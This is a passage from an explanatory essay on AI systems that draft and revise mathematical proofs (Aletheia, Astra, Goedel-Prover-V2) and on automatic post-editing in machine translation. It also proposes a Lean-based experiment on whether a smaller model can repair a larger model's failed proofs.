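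Google DeepMind's Aletheia also drafts, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia can search the web to confirm theorems and avoid made-up references. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists its results from February 2026. In a study of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it solved four open ones without human help. When eleven mathematicians released ten unpublished lemmas from their own research as a test, a majority of assessors accepted its proofs of six.

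These results are impressive, but they reflect the performance of whole systems. The drafts come from a very strong model with web access and many attempts, so we can't tell from the number of solved problems how many needed revision. Goedel-Prover-V2 tested the same models with and without revision, so its results show the effect of revision more clearly.

Proofs of new results can also be formally checked. In August 2026, OpenAI released its model Astra's results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also records this release.

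### Size and training

Post-editing is more like using a small corrector than proof revision is, because a separate model corrects the draft and nothing certifies the result. But in most rounds, entrants didn't know what the translation system was or how large it was, so the yearly gains can't be sorted by the corrector's size relative to the translator's. Some correctors were full translation systems. *Adapting Neural Machine Translation for Automatic Post-Editing* (Sharma, Gupta and Nelakanti, 2021) describes one made by training a leading translation system further to edit.

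Correctors also had training that the translation systems lacked, because they learned from thousands of human corrections of that system's output on the same kind of text. In *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (2018), one of that year's leading teams suspected that most of its gains on neural drafts came from repairing a flaw in how the translation system split words into pieces, which the system's builders could easily have fixed. The team guessed that no entry would have beaten the system if its builders had put in as much effort as the entrants. A fair test would train the translation system on the same corrections, just as Vernikos and colleagues trained a model of the corrector's size to work without drafts.

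In proof revision, the checker detects errors and, in Lean's case, helps locate them, so the model mostly has to repair them. Goedel-Prover-V2 is good evidence that a model can repair some proofs it failed to write at first. Because the same model generates and corrects the proofs, this isn't evidence about whether a smaller model could repair them.

Lean would make that easy to test. Researchers could have the 8-billion-parameter model repair proofs that the 32-billion-parameter model had failed to complete, then have it attempt the same problems from scratch using the same amount of compute. If repair succeeded more often, the larger model's drafts would have made the problems easier for the smaller one. The result would apply only where a checker reports what is wrong.
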